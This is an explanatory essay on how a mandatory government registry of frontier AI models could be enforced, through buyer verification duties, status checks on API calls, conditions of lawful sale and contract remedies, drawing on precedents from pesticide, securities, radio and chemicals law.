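# How Mandatory Registration of AI Models Could Be Enforced

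## What an AI model registry is and why enforcement is a separate question

An AI model registry is a government database in which developers must record specified facts about certain AI models. Governments already keep registers of companies, medical devices, pesticides and securities offerings, mostly so that officials know what exists and whom to hold responsible for it. A few early registries cover AI. China announced one for some kinds of algorithms in 2021, and the European Union's AI Act sets one up for systems in high-risk uses such as policing and education, though the EU registry works mainly as a contact directory.

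The proposals for a fuller registry come from a small group of people. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) argued that governments know only what companies choose to tell them about advanced AI, and that compulsory registration is the obvious first remedy. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar a former justice of the California Supreme Court, and Tim O'Reilly a technology publisher. Fourteen months later, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) published a much longer design document, *AI Model Registries*. Hadfield co-wrote it, and Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated on it, so it is better read as a detailed version of the same idea than as independent support.

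Both proposals mainly target frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the most advanced level of their time, although McKernon and colleagues would also include some smaller, specialised ones. Because "most advanced" is too vague for a law, legislators usually set the line by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. New York's new AI law, for example, counts a model as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), according to the insurance publisher IRMI. The registration threshold is the level above which a model must be registered. Models below it are exempt, so an "unregistered model" here is one that breaks the rule because it is above the threshold and nobody has registered it.

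Where to put the threshold is partly a question of what it is for. Hadfield and her co-authors suggested a point slightly above GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, explains that they chose it as the point where governments stop being able to see what is going on, and not as an estimate of where danger begins. McKernon and colleagues offer an example with several alternative triggers, any one of which would be enough:

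- at least 10^26 operations in training;
- at least 10^14 tokens of training data (a token is a word or a fragment of one);
- at least 10^12 parameters active while the model runs (parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how the model behaves);
- at least 10^23 operations, for models that specialise in a high-risk field such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or that demonstrably make harm in such a field easier.

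Many customers use a model through an application programming interface (API). Their software sends requests over the internet to a model running on someone else's computers and gets the output back, so the customer never has a copy of the model. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so the developer cannot shut it off after release.

### What developers would disclose, to whom and when

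Hadfield and colleagues proposed that developers give the registry only descriptions of a model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, and keep the model itself and the data files. Developers would submit these descriptions confidentially to a secure office, perhaps inside the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security. The proposal sets no filing date, but it would make it unlawful to deploy or use an unregistered model, so in practice developers would have to register a model by the day they deploy it.

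McKernon and colleagues describe what a registry entry would contain. It would begin with the company's legal name, registration number, address and an emergency contact. It would then give the model's parameter count, its training compute (including later fine-tuning), the amount and types of training data, and a description of the architecture general enough to protect trade secrets. The developer would say whether the weights or source code are open, how it protects them from theft, what the model is for, and how it monitors the model after release. It would also submit the results of any safety or capability tests it had run, but it would not have to run particular tests.

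Some details of a registry entry matter for enforcement. The stated compute figure should fall within 10% of an independent assessment, which requires someone able to make that assessment. A developer that serves its model from rented machines should name the cloud provider, which would give officials a second party to ask. The design leaves out the location of data centres and most hardware details, because a leak could help saboteurs and because companies would resist. It also leaves out, at least at first, the source and copyright status of training data. Hadfield's 2026 article does ask for the sources of the data, so even advocates of registration don't fully agree on what an entry should contain.

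A government agency would run the registry and keep most of its contents confidential. The public part would be a searchable list of registered models, each with a unique identifier. Developers would confirm or update their entries twice a year. They could group related models into a "family", and would file a new full entry when a version exceeded the family's previous maximum size, compute or data by, say, 20%.

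McKernon and colleagues would require developers to register an AI model by the time it is publicly deployed. Drug makers must register earlier, before clinical trials start, and pesticide makers before manufacture. McKernon and colleagues accept that an AI model can also do harm before release, through loss of control during testing or theft of its weights. They still prefer the later deadline because an early filing would contain guesses about capabilities and final compute, and because developers train many versions they never release. President Biden's 2023 executive order applied earlier, requiring developers to tell the government about the training of models above 10^26 operations. The Trump administration repealed that order in January 2025.

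### Registration, licensing and voluntary notification

Registration requires only disclosure. A developer that files accurate information may proceed, whatever officials think of the model. Under licensing, the developer needs permission, which officials can withhold. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a licensing scheme in the MONITOR Act, a bill before the US Congress that would require developers of advanced models to get approval before each release. Under voluntary notification, a developer can tell the government nothing without breaking any rule. One example is a US executive order that, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), invites companies to give national security agencies early access to their models but gives the government no power to approve or block a launch.

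In practice, the line between registration and licensing is less clear. By October 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI …* (Conner, 2026) was applying the word "licensing" to a federal framework that the administration had not yet published. Registration can also become more like licensing. Hadfield wants the government to be able to suspend a registration when serious risks come to light, after which customers would have to stop using the model. Nobody would need permission to start under her scheme, but the power to suspend goes beyond a plain filing duty, and a developer might reasonably consider it before filing.

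As of early December 2026, the US has no federal registry of AI models, and Congress has passed none of the three frontier-AI bills that Hashim and colleagues consider serious. New York will require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement starting on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026).

### Why a duty to register does not enforce itself

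Even if the law requires registration, a developer may leave a qualifying model unregistered to save the time that reporting takes or to avoid further regulation. McKernon and colleagues identify both motives, and the second is probably the stronger. They insist that the registry is no "foot in the door" for excessive rules, and they would attach no safety standards to it. But they also list what a government could later build on it, including licences, compulsory audits, mandatory off-switches and, in extreme cases, pauses in development. Even a developer who believes the assurance can see that registering would make all of these easier to apply to its model.

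For silence to be a bad bet, someone has to notice the breach, and someone has to respond by refusing the model or punishing the developer. The response must also cost the developer more than silence was worth. Let G be the gain from staying silent, p the chance that anyone notices, q the chance that a person or agency that has noticed does something about it, and S the resulting cost to the developer. A developer that does the sum will register only if

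p × q × S > G (plus whatever other reasons it has to obey the law).

If, for illustration, one breach in five came to light and half of those led to any response, S would have to exceed ten times G. The expected penalty can therefore be small even when the fine on paper is heavy. This calculation also assumes that the developer weighs S against G. A firm that has never heard of the duty to register will not respond to a larger S, though it may respond to a customer who asks for its registration number.

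Failures to register are hard to notice. Officials want a registry because they lack facts about models' size, compute and capability, and they need developers to supply them. But officials need those same facts to tell whether a developer who filed nothing was required to file. A developer with no entry in the database may have no model, an exempt model, or one it should have registered, and the database doesn't show which. Hadfield and colleagues expect a registry to help expose the companies and individuals who evade it. It may, but only where evidence from outside the registry shows that the missing model exists and is large enough to require registration.

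The response to an unregistered model can also fail. A customer who finds no registry entry for a model may buy it anyway if buyers face no consequences for doing so. An agency may know that a model is unregistered but lack the staff to pursue the case, or lack power over a developer with no offices or assets in the country. So a proposal can be right about what developers should disclose and still leave many models unregistered.

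### Where enforcement could act

A frontier model depends on a chain of companies. Firms such as Nvidia make the specialised chips. McKernon and colleagues report that training a frontier model typically takes tens to hundreds of thousands of these chips, at a hardware cost in the billions of dollars. Data-centre owners install the chips, and those that rent out computing power are called cloud providers. The developer trains the model and may sell it directly, or another firm may resell access or build the model into a phone or a search engine. The buyer may be a business, a private person or a government agency.

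Each of the five enforcement methods takes hold at a different place:

| Place in the chain | Method | What the law or policy would demand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | none of the five | – |
| Cloud provider | customer check | find out who the customer is and what the computing is for |
| Developer | direct penalties | register, or face fines and other sanctions |
| Seller | condition of sale | sell or offer a model only if it is registered |
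| Commercial buyer | buyer duty | verify registration before using a model |
| Government buyer | procurement condition | exclude suppliers or products that fail the requirement |

The list of methods does not include registering and tracking chips, although McKernon and colleagues mention proposals to do so. A government could use such schemes to locate computing power, but they would help with model registration only indirectly, by showing officials where to look.

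Apart from direct penalties, these methods rely heavily on gatekeepers, which are third parties, such as buyers, cloud providers or online shops, that the law requires to refuse unregistered models. Gatekeepers are useful because they already deal with the developer and may learn things that an agency would not. But one company can fill several roles in the chain. Google, for example, designs its own AI chips, runs a cloud business, and trains and sells models. A rule that requires cloud providers to question developers has little effect when both are the same company.

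Enforcement also depends on when registration falls due. A cloud provider can question a developer during training, months before there is anything to sell. But if registration is due only at public deployment, the developer is not yet in breach, and the provider has no missing registration to act on. It could report a large training run to the government, or check again when the developer returns to rent machines for serving the finished model to customers. Sellers and buyers get involved later, when registration is normally already due, and have the simpler task of checking whether the model is in the registry.

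### Four test cases

The methods are easiest to compare on particular developers, and four invented ones cover most of the difficulty.

The careless domestic firm trains a model just over the threshold on rented cloud machines and sells it to businesses at home. It fails to register by mistake, because its lawyers missed the new law or its engineers miscalculated the compute and concluded that the model was exempt. It has an address, a bank account and customers who could ask it questions.

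The foreign developer trains its model on machines abroad and sells access by API. Customers in the registering country need only an internet connection and a means of payment. The developer has no office there and no property a court could seize, but it wants revenue from those customers.

In the third case a company, say a bank, downloads an open-weight model above the threshold that the developer never registered, and runs it on its own servers for its own work. The bank signs no contract with the developer, pays it nothing, and sends it no requests after downloading the model. Hadfield leaves open whether such a business should have to check registration. She notes that open-weight models were considerably smaller than GPT-4 and so fell outside the frontier, but newer open-weight models have made that observation out of date.

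The last developer builds a model above the threshold in its own data centre and uses it only inside the company, for instance to write software or do research. Under a rule that ties registration to public deployment, the developer may never have to register the model.

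## The case for making buyers check registration

Hadfield has supported some form of duty on buyers since her first article on registries. In 2023, she and colleagues proposed banning companies, individuals and government bodies from using unregistered models. In their example, if the law required OpenAI to register the successor to GPT-4, nobody could lawfully use that model until OpenAI had done so. Customers would therefore have a good reason to ask for evidence of registration.

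A year later McKernon and colleagues made this duty the main sanction and fines on developers the secondary one. They call it "injunctive action", meaning the removal of the market for unregistered models. Part of their argument is that an agency that has to find and prosecute offenders itself, such as the US tax authority, can only do as much as its budget and staff allow. Businesses already choose suppliers and sign contracts, so a check at that point needs few officials. Their precedents include pharmacies, which must confirm that a licensed practitioner wrote a prescription for a controlled drug, and E-Verify, a US government system that employers use to check a worker's right to work.

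In her 2026 article, Hadfield limits the duty to check registration to commercial buyers. She compares it to the duties of employers and banks, who face penalties if they skip their checks. The comparison only helps her case if those checks work, which is an empirical question. She expects the duty to affect foreign developers too, because in practice they would have to register to sell to businesses in the country. She also calls suspending a registration an "off-switch". If one developer disclosed a dangerous capability that its rivals had not yet tested for, officials could suspend the rivals' registrations too.

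A buyer duty could greatly raise p, the chance that someone notices a breach. Suppose a developer sells to 200 businesses and each has an independent 5% chance of checking. The chance that at least one checks is 1 − 0.95^200, or more than 99.99%. But a buyer who checks and walks away removes only its own revenue, so if the customers are all the same size, the developer should expect to lose about 5% of its revenue. One discovery would cost the developer more than that only if somebody told the agency. Under the proposals, buyers would verify registration but would not have to report what they find, and adding a duty to report would take little extra effort.

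### How a purchase would work

Suppose a bank wants to build a customer-service tool that uses a foreign developer's model through an API. Before signing a contract, someone at the bank looks up the model's unique identifier on the registry's public search page. They don't search by product name because one name can refer to several models. McKernon and colleagues note that the name GPT-3 came to cover at least fifty.

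The registry could also issue the developer a digital certificate, a short file containing the identifier and signed with the registry's secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the registry issued the file and that nobody has altered it. McKernon and colleagues also suggest a logo for products and advertising, though a logo is much easier to copy. A genuine certificate proves that the registry gave this identifier to this developer, but it doesn't prove which model a buyer is using, because the developer runs the model on its own machines and could serve a different one through the API.

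The bank's lawyers would then ask for a warranty, a promise in the contract that a stated fact is true, with compensation if it is false. The developer would promise that the model is either registered or demonstrably below the threshold. McKernon and colleagues expect large customers to insist on this, particularly companies that build models into phones, search engines and other software.

If the bank skips all of this and uses an unregistered model, it faces a fine that depends on how much it used the model and, for a large organisation, on its annual turnover. McKernon and colleagues give no percentages. At 1% of turnover, for example, a firm with a turnover of $2 million would pay $20,000 and a bank with a turnover of $20 billion would pay $200 million. The fine may not need to be that high, because the buyer has much less at stake than the developer. If a registered rival is nearly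 as good, the unregistered model gives the bank only a small advantage in price or quality.

McKernon and colleagues focus mainly on businesses, because they think that prosecuting every member of the public who uses a language model would waste public resources. They also suggest that the buyer duty could start 6 to 12 months after the registry opens, with a public education campaign in the meantime. Developers also need that time to register their models. If the duty applied on the day the registry opened, no model would yet have an entry, and businesses would have to stop using every model above the threshold.

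### Checking again at each API call

A buyer who checks registration only at the time of purchase won't learn of a later suspension. Hadfield therefore suggests that buyers may have to verify a model's status continuously, potentially at each API call (a single request to the model). She leaves the technical design open. In a simple version, the bank's software sends the model's identifier to a status server at the registry before it sends a request to the model. The server returns a signed answer, "registered" or "suspended", with an expiry time. The software then either sends the request or blocks it and alerts the staff.

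Web browsers have had this problem for years. A website's security certificate is a signed file in which a certificate authority vouches that an encryption key belongs to that site. It can be valid for over a year, but the authority may need to revoke it sooner, for instance if someone steals the key. For a long time, browsers could check for revocation by querying the authority's server live, using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP).

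Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority, switched off its OCSP service in August 2025. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) reports that the service handled about 340 billion requests a month at its peak that year. Let's Encrypt closed it partly because of cost but mainly to protect privacy, since each query showed the authority which website someone at a particular internet address was visiting. Live checks of a model registry would have the same flaw, because they would give a government office a running record of which businesses use which models, and how heavily.

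Live checks also take time. Mozilla's article *CRLite* gives a median delay of 100 milliseconds for an OCSP request. Few people would notice that delay in a single chatbot reply, but a program that makes 200 calls one after another would take 20 seconds longer.

The software also needs a rule for when it can't reach the status server. It can treat the certificate as invalid ("hard fail") or carry on as if it were valid ("soft fail"). ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), a blog post on browser security, explains why browsers at the time used soft fail. Connections often fail when there is no attack, and under hard fail anyone who disabled a status server would also make many websites unreachable. But soft fail, which an earlier ImperialViolet post (2012) compared to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash", is nearly useless against a serious attacker, because someone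 who can intercept a user's traffic to a website can usually block the status query as well.

Soft fail would do less damage in a model registry because a foreign developer with a suspended model normally can't cut the bank's connection to a government server. The 2014 post makes a similar exception for signed programs sent by email, because the sender usually can't block the check. The main weakness in a registry is that a buyer who wants to keep using a suspended model can block the query and blame an outage. Hard fail would prevent this, but then a fault in one government server could stop AI tools across the economy. A reasonable compromise is a grace period. The software would keep working for, say, 24 hours after its last valid answer expires, log every failed check, and then stop.

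Browser makers have since found a way to avoid most of these trade-offs. Firefox now downloads a compressed list of all revoked certificates, updates it every 12 hours and checks each site against the copy on the user's computer. The downloads total about 300 kilobytes a day for a list of roughly four million revocations. A registry of frontier models would have far fewer entries. A thousand entries of 300 bytes each would come to 300 kilobytes, so the bank could keep a complete copy, refresh it every few minutes and check it at every call. The government would not learn which models the bank uses, and the bank could keep checking models during a short outage at the registry.

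Very short-lived certificates are another option. The CA/Browser Forum (2023), the industry body that sets rules for certificates, proposed a type that would last at most ten days, or seven if issued from 15 March 2026. Certificate authorities would not have to revoke these certificates because they expire so soon. A model registry could issue one-day certificates and suspend a model by not renewing its certificate.

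### How storage time delays a suspension

All of these designs store a result, and the storage time limits how long a suspended model can stay in use. Suppose the bank's software makes 50 model requests a second, day and night, and fetches a new status each time the stored one expires. If a suspension comes at a random moment, the software will detect it after half the storage time on average, and after the full storage time at worst.

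| Storage time | Status checks | Average delay | Longest delay | Average number of requests sent after suspension |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none (check at every call) | 4,320,000 a day | about zero | about zero | about zero |
| 5 minutes | 288 a day | 2.5 minutes | 5 minutes | 7,500 |
| 1 hour | 24 a day | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 90,000 |
| 24 hours | 1 a day | 12 hours | 24 hours | 2,160,000 |
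| 7 days | 1 a week | 3.5 days | 7 days | 15,120,000 |

If the bank stores each result for five minutes, it makes 15,000 times fewer checks than if it stores none, and it learns of a suspension two and a half minutes late on average. That delay seems unlikely to matter for any suspension, so Hadfield's per-call check probably doesn't need a live query each time.

Delays can also add up. If the bank buys through a reseller that passes on a 23-hour-old status, and the bank then stores it for another 24 hours, the suspended model could stay in use for 47 hours. To prevent this, the rules should count storage time from when the registry signed the status. A 24-hour grace period would allow up to another day of use whenever the registry can't be reached.

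### What a missing entry tells the buyer

The look-up works well when it finds the model, but a buyer who finds no entry can't tell from it whether the model is exempt or should have been registered. McKernon and colleagues apply the buyer duty only to models that meet the criteria for registration, so a buyer may lawfully use an exempt model that has no entry.

A buyer also cannot easily tell whether a model must be registered. A customer who uses a model through an API sees none of the figures that trigger registration, such as training compute. The model's performance is only a weak clue, because McKernon and colleagues expect developers to get more capability out of the same compute as their methods improve.

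Everyone an employer hires needs the right to work, so the employer should refuse any candidate who can't show it. The same rule doesn't suit buyers of AI models, because most models don't need to be registered. Suppose businesses can choose among 1,000 models, of which 40 are above the threshold for registration, and developers have registered 36 of those 40. A buyer who searches for all 1,000 will find no entry for 964, but only 4 of those are illegally unregistered. Refusing every model without an entry would mean turning away 240 exempt models for each illegal one, while accepting them all would let all 4 illegal models through.

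One fix is to have the seller sign a declaration that the model is exempt because it is below every threshold. The warranty that McKernon and colleagues describe comes close to this. The buyer would then refuse any model that came with neither a registry entry nor a signed declaration. This would help a lot with careless domestic firms, whose engineers would have to do the compute calculation before they could sign. A seller evading registration would also have to make a false statement, which is easier to punish than silence. But the declaration would do little about a foreign developer who is willing to lie and has no assets within a court's reach, and a bank that downloads an open-weight model may have no seller to ask for one.

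Lawmakers would also have to decide when a declaration protects the buyer from fines. If it always did, buyers would collect declarations and check nothing else, but if a false declaration gave no protection, buyers would be punished for facts they had no means of checking. The sensible rule is to protect buyers unless they knew, or had clear reason to suspect, that the declaration was false. Most of the burden would then move back to the developer, and the agency would still have to find the false declarations.

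With a public list of exempt models, every lawful model would appear either in the registry or on the list, and buyers could refuse anything else. But every developer would have to file something, including small firms and researchers whose models pose little risk. McKernon and colleagues set their thresholds to avoid filling the registry with thousands of such models. A one-line filing would keep the burden small, but unless the agency had some way to measure compute, it would still be taking the developer's word that a model was exempt.

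The agency could instead publish a list of forbidden models, those it has suspended or found to be unregistered, and buyers would only have to refuse these. They could easily automate the check, and they would refuse an exempt model only if the agency had listed it by mistake. But buyers would no longer help to discover unregistered models, which was much of the reason for involving them.

Combining the signed declaration with the list of forbidden models is probably the best option. It would catch honest mistakes and make suspensions effective. It would not expose a developer who conceals a model's size and signs a false declaration, because buyers cannot detect this without outside evidence about how the developer trained the model.

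### Objections from buyers and developers

Small businesses may find the duty hard to meet. A single look-up takes a few minutes, but a dental practice with a dozen software subscriptions may not know which of them contain an AI model, let alone who developed it. McKernon and colleagues can answer that the fines would be graduated and that the pressure would fall mainly on the companies that build models into products. Lawmakers could go further and apply the duty only to firms that buy directly from a developer or resell access. The dental practice would then rely on its software supplier, as it already does for most other legal requirements. This exemption would weaken enforcement little, since the supplier has to check anyway.

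Over-refusal is more worrying, because it harms developers who have done nothing wrong. A cautious buyer that can be fined for using an unregistered model, but not for rejecting an exempt one, will tend to reject any model that isn't in the registry. Small developers would then lose sales to the large companies whose models are registered. The duty doesn't apply to exempt models, but that only helps if the buyer can show that a model is exempt. A declaration of exemption that protects the buyer would remove most of the incentive to refuse. Exempt developers might also register voluntarily to reassure customers, but the registry would then start to fill with the small models its designers wanted to keep out.

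A different objection is that suspension would let officials halt a service that thousands of businesses depend on. The 2023 proposal made de-registration the minimum penalty for inadequate or deceptive disclosure. If buyers were allowed to use only registered models, a badly completed form could therefore cut off every customer of a widely used model, a penalty far out of proportion to the fault. Hadfield's 2026 version ties suspension to "significant enough risks", but she does not say who would judge the risk or how a developer could appeal.

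A 19-day halt that began in June 2026 gives some idea of what a sudden loss of access looks like. The US government used export-control powers to order Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the letter arrived at 5:21 pm and gave no specific details of the security concern. The company disabled both models for all customers. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply and could not verify users' nationality in real time, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, reports that the government later lifted the controls and that access began to return on 1 July.

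Supporters of a registry can point out that the government did this without one. It can already halt a model that a domestic developer serves itself, and a registration law could limit that power by requiring written reasons, a quick court hearing and an automatic end date. That reply is fair for domestic developers, but suspension would give officials a new power over foreign ones. Officials may be unable to make a company abroad switch off its model, but they could order every business at home to stop using it. Hadfield counts this as an advantage, and it is also why the law would need the procedural limits from the start.

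### The same duty for people who deal with AI agents

Hadfield wants a similar rule for AI agents, which are systems that take a general instruction, make a plan and carry it out with tools such as email or online payment. The agent itself would be registered, and under some liability rules the entry would have to name an accountable person or company. Anyone doing business with the agent would have to check that its registration is valid. The main purpose is to ensure there is somebody to sue. Revocation would work here too, because law-abiding businesses would stop dealing with an agent once officials revoked its registration, and it would lose most of its economic value.

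*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes harsher terms. Agents that take economically significant actions would have to belong to a registered "A-corp", a type of company that people own and agents run. A business that failed to verify an agent's credentials might share liability for the agent's conduct. A lighter version would apply only in high-risk areas like finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure.

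Another route is to reward registration. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a tiered scheme by the legal scholar Werbach, in which those who register the agents they deploy receive legal protections in return.

The most recent plan Hadfield has co-authored is much less strict. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a system, designed at a workshop in August, in which verification is "optional and tiered". A business could ignore an agent's identity, confirm only that it has an identifier, or query a registry for details such as what the agent is authorized to do. The system could start without new legislation or a new government body. No business would be fined for skipping the check, so the system relies on businesses wanting to know whom they are dealing with. A bank has good reason to check before it opens an account, but a shop that has already received payment for a $20 order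 has almost no reason to do so.

Agent registration has a similar missing-entry problem. *How to Count AIs* places no new identification duties on people acting for themselves, so a business that receives an order without credentials can't tell whether it comes from a human or an unregistered agent. An agent that passes for a human can avoid the check.

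## The case for making registration a condition of lawful sale

A registration law can also set a condition of sale, which makes selling an unregistered model an offence in itself.

Making registration a condition of lawful sale gives enforcers more evidence of violations and more ways to act on them. Outsiders rarely see a failure to register, but a sale involves a customer, a contract and a payment, usually in the customer's own country. Resellers and companies that build the model into their products are sellers too, so officials can act against them when the developer is out of reach. Officials can also order a product off the market, and customers may be able to cancel their contracts or claim refunds.

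Hadfield wants registration to bind sellers as well as buyers, and cites pesticides and securities, which already require it. Like McKernon and colleagues, though, she concentrates on penalties. Older registration laws have a wider range of remedies that an AI law could borrow.

### Four laws that tie registration to sale

US pesticide law is the plainest example of making registration a condition of lawful sale. The statute, as published on the government site govinfo, makes it unlawful to "distribute or sell" a pesticide that is unregistered, or whose registration officials have cancelled or suspended, unless the Environmental Protection Agency has authorised the sale. Selling a registered pesticide is also an offence if its composition differs from the one in its registration statement.

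The pesticide remedies, also on govinfo, apply to the goods as well as the seller. The agency can send a "stop sale, use, or removal" order to anyone who holds the product, and a court can have unregistered stock seized and destroyed, including imports. Wholesalers, shops and other distributors face civil penalties of up to $5,000 per offence. A producer who knowingly breaks the law faces a fine of up to $50,000, a year in prison, or both. (These are the statute's own figures, before any adjustment for inflation.)

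A shop can escape the penalties if it holds a signed guaranty that the pesticide was lawfully registered when the shop bought it. The guaranty must be signed by the registrant or by a US resident who sold the shop the product, and the penalties then fall on whoever signed. This is close to the signed declaration that would protect buyers of AI models. Adding the residence rule would be useful because it would prevent a reseller of AI models from relying on a promise from an unregistered company abroad.

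US securities law gives the main remedy to the buyer. With some exemptions, the Securities Act of 1933 (available on govinfo) bars anyone from using the mail or interstate commerce to offer a security before a registration statement is filed, or to sell one before the statement takes effect. A buyer of an unregistered security can return it and recover the price with interest, minus any income it paid, or claim damages if they have already sold it. Buyers don't have to prove that the seller was careless or that the missing registration caused their loss. They must sue within one year of the violation, and no later than three years after the security was first offered to the public. A contract term that waives these rights is void.

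The Federal Communications Commission forbids anyone to market radio equipment without a valid authorisation. eCFR's *Marketing of Radio-frequency Devices* defines marketing to include sale, lease and advertising, as well as importing or shipping for those purposes. Authorisation depends on meeting technical standards, so the scheme is closer to licensing than to registration. Its most useful feature for AI is that a manufacturer may sign conditional contracts before authorisation, if it tells buyers that delivery depends on approval and explains any refund policy. The manufacturer must keep records of these contracts for 60 months and, if approval fails, retrieve any devices already sent to shops. An AI developer could likewise sign up customers while it completes its registry entry, but not give them access until the entry is complete.

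The underlying radio statute, on govinfo, also forbids making, importing or using devices that break the rules. The government can seize devices made, sold or advertised with "willful and knowing intent" to violate those rules, according to vLex's *47 U.S.C. § 510 Forfeiture of Communications Devices*.

The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, applies earlier still. Under *Article 5 No data, no market* (2014), nobody may manufacture a substance in the EU or place it on the market without any registration the regulation requires. The threshold is one tonne a year, according to *Registration*, a guide from Ireland's Health and Safety Authority. National governments set the penalties, which must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" under *Article 126 Penalties for non-compliance* (2020). Czech authorities can impose a fine of up to 5 million koruna (about €196,000) or order the substance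 withdrawn from the market, according to CIRS's *Report on the penalties applicable for infringement*. They can also suspend a business licence or destroy the stock at the owner's expense.

Seizure and destruction work poorly for AI. Officials can order a domestic reseller to stop selling, but an API customer holds nothing to confiscate, and the foreign developer's servers are abroad. The securities remedy works better because it targets money.

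### What happens to an unregistered seller's contracts

Even without a refund provision, a court may refuse to make a customer pay a seller who broke the law. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of US contract law by the American Law Institute, sellers who lack a required licence or registration can't enforce a customer's promise to pay if two conditions are met. The requirement must have a regulatory purpose rather than just raise revenue, and the policy behind it must clearly outweigh the interest in enforcing the contract. A judge might well decide that failure to file a form doesn't meet that test. Legislators who want unregistered sellers to lose their fees should therefore say so in the statute.

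A court's refusal to enforce the contract helps only a customer who still owes money. Rescission also helps a customer who has already paid, because it undoes the contract and each side returns what it received. A bank can't return six months of chatbot answers the way an investor can return a bond, so a court would probably deduct the value of those answers from the bank's refund.

A warranty gives the customer a claim for damages instead. If the developer promised that its model was registered and it wasn't, the developer owes the customer enough to put it in the position it would have been in if the promise had been true. Many commercial contracts also contain a general promise to comply with the law, and selling an unregistered model would break that promise even if the contract never mentions a registry. But suppliers often cap their damages in the same contract, so lawmakers would need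 something like the rule against waivers in securities law.

Hadfield notes that a company's capacity to sue depends on its registration as a business. Most US states bar an out-of-state company from suing in their courts if it has been doing business there without registering. These laws are fairly mild, because the company can usually register late and then sue, and they generally don't cover purely interstate business, which would include many API sales. They also require companies to register themselves, not their products, so an AI law would need its own bar on suing.

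If unregistered developers cannot collect fees, the law would have to settle whether registering late restores that right. Denying them all fees even after they register would be a stronger deterrent, but it would give a developer that has already broken the law less reason to come forward. Since the registry exists to collect information, it seems better to let developers collect fees for service they provide after registering, but not for earlier service.

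### A yearly API contract under each rule

Suppose a bank agrees to pay a developer $1.2 million for a year's API access, half on 1 January and half on 1 July. At the end of June the bank learns that the model is above the registration threshold but unregistered, and stops using it. A registered rival charges $700,000 for the remaining six months, which is $100,000 more than the bank expected to pay, and switching to it costs another $150,000. The interest rate is 5% a year.

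| Rule | The $600,000 already paid | The $600,000 due on 1 July | Other money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Official penalties only, as for pesticides and EU chemicals | Developer keeps it unless contract law gives the bank a claim | Depends on contract law | Any fine goes to the state |
| Conditional contract, as for radio equipment | Refund depends on the policy the developer disclosed | Depends on the contract; service could not lawfully begin | Officials may impose penalties |
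| Court refuses to enforce | Developer usually keeps it | Bank need not pay | None |
| Rescission | Bank recovers it, minus the value of six months' use | Bank need not pay | None |
| Refund with interest, as for securities | Bank recovers all of it | Bank need not pay | Bank gets $15,000 interest |
| Warranty of registration | Developer keeps it, since the bank had the service | Bank can end the contract and need not pay | Bank recovers $250,000 |
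| No lawsuit until registration | Developer keeps it | Developer cannot sue for it yet | None |

Under rescission the bank might recover almost nothing, because six months of a good model could easily be worth $600,000. The securities-style refund is far harsher on the developer. If 200 customers had each paid $600,000 and all claimed refunds once the breach became public, the developer would owe $120 million plus interest. Even customers who had never looked at the registry could claim, whereas under a buyer duty the developer loses only the customers who check. Customers owed a refund would also have a better reason to pursue the case than an understaffed agency.

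The refund also gives the bank six months of free service, which is hard to justify if the bank lost nothing. A customer who knew from the start that the model was unregistered could use it for most of a year and then ask for its money back. Lawmakers could refuse refunds to buyers who knew, and deduct the value of the service already used when the developer made an honest mistake. A developer that deliberately hid its model's size would still have to refund the full price.

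A judgment for $615,000 may be worthless against a foreign developer with no assets in the country, but the bank can still keep the $600,000 it hasn't paid. Refusing to enforce the contract therefore works best when customers pay in arrears. A developer planning to evade registration would presumably ask for payment up front.

The bank also has to show that the law required registration, but it can't see the training compute. Securities law puts the burden of proving an exemption on the company that claims it, as the US Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Ralston Purina* (1953). If an AI law did the same, the bank would show that it bought the model and that the registry had no entry, and the developer would have to produce its training records. This would deal with the missing-entry problem much better than a buyer could alone. But it would also expose small, exempt developers to lawsuits from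 customers who only want their money back. To limit these suits, a court could ask the customer for some initial evidence of the model's size, or dismiss the case early if the developer had signed a declaration of exemption and kept the records to support it.

### What counts as a sale

A customer who buys API access pays for output from a model on someone else's computer and never receives the model itself. A court could reasonably call that a service, so a ban on "selling a model" might miss the main way that developers make money from frontier models. One fix, based on the radio rule's broad definition of marketing, is to forbid anyone to sell, offer or provide access to an unregistered model. The law should also treat access as continuing for as long as the service runs. Otherwise a customer who signed before a suspension could lawfully keep using the model until the contract came up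 for renewal.

A condition on sale also has to be worded carefully to cover free chatbots. The EU's AI Act covers them by including any supply in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not the user pays.

Registration is harder to apply to models inside other products. REACH covers substances on their own, in mixtures and in finished articles, though for articles the Irish guide mentions only those intended to release the substance. A similar line would work for AI, covering products that give users access to a model. A phone whose owner can talk to the model would be covered, but a car would not be covered merely because an engineer used the model to design a bracket.

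The phone maker could be treated like a shop under the pesticide guaranty, which protects the shop only if the product is still in "the same unbroken package". A phone maker that passes on API access unchanged could rely on the developer's guaranty. A company that fine-tunes the model has changed the product, and should have to check whether the modified version needs a new entry.

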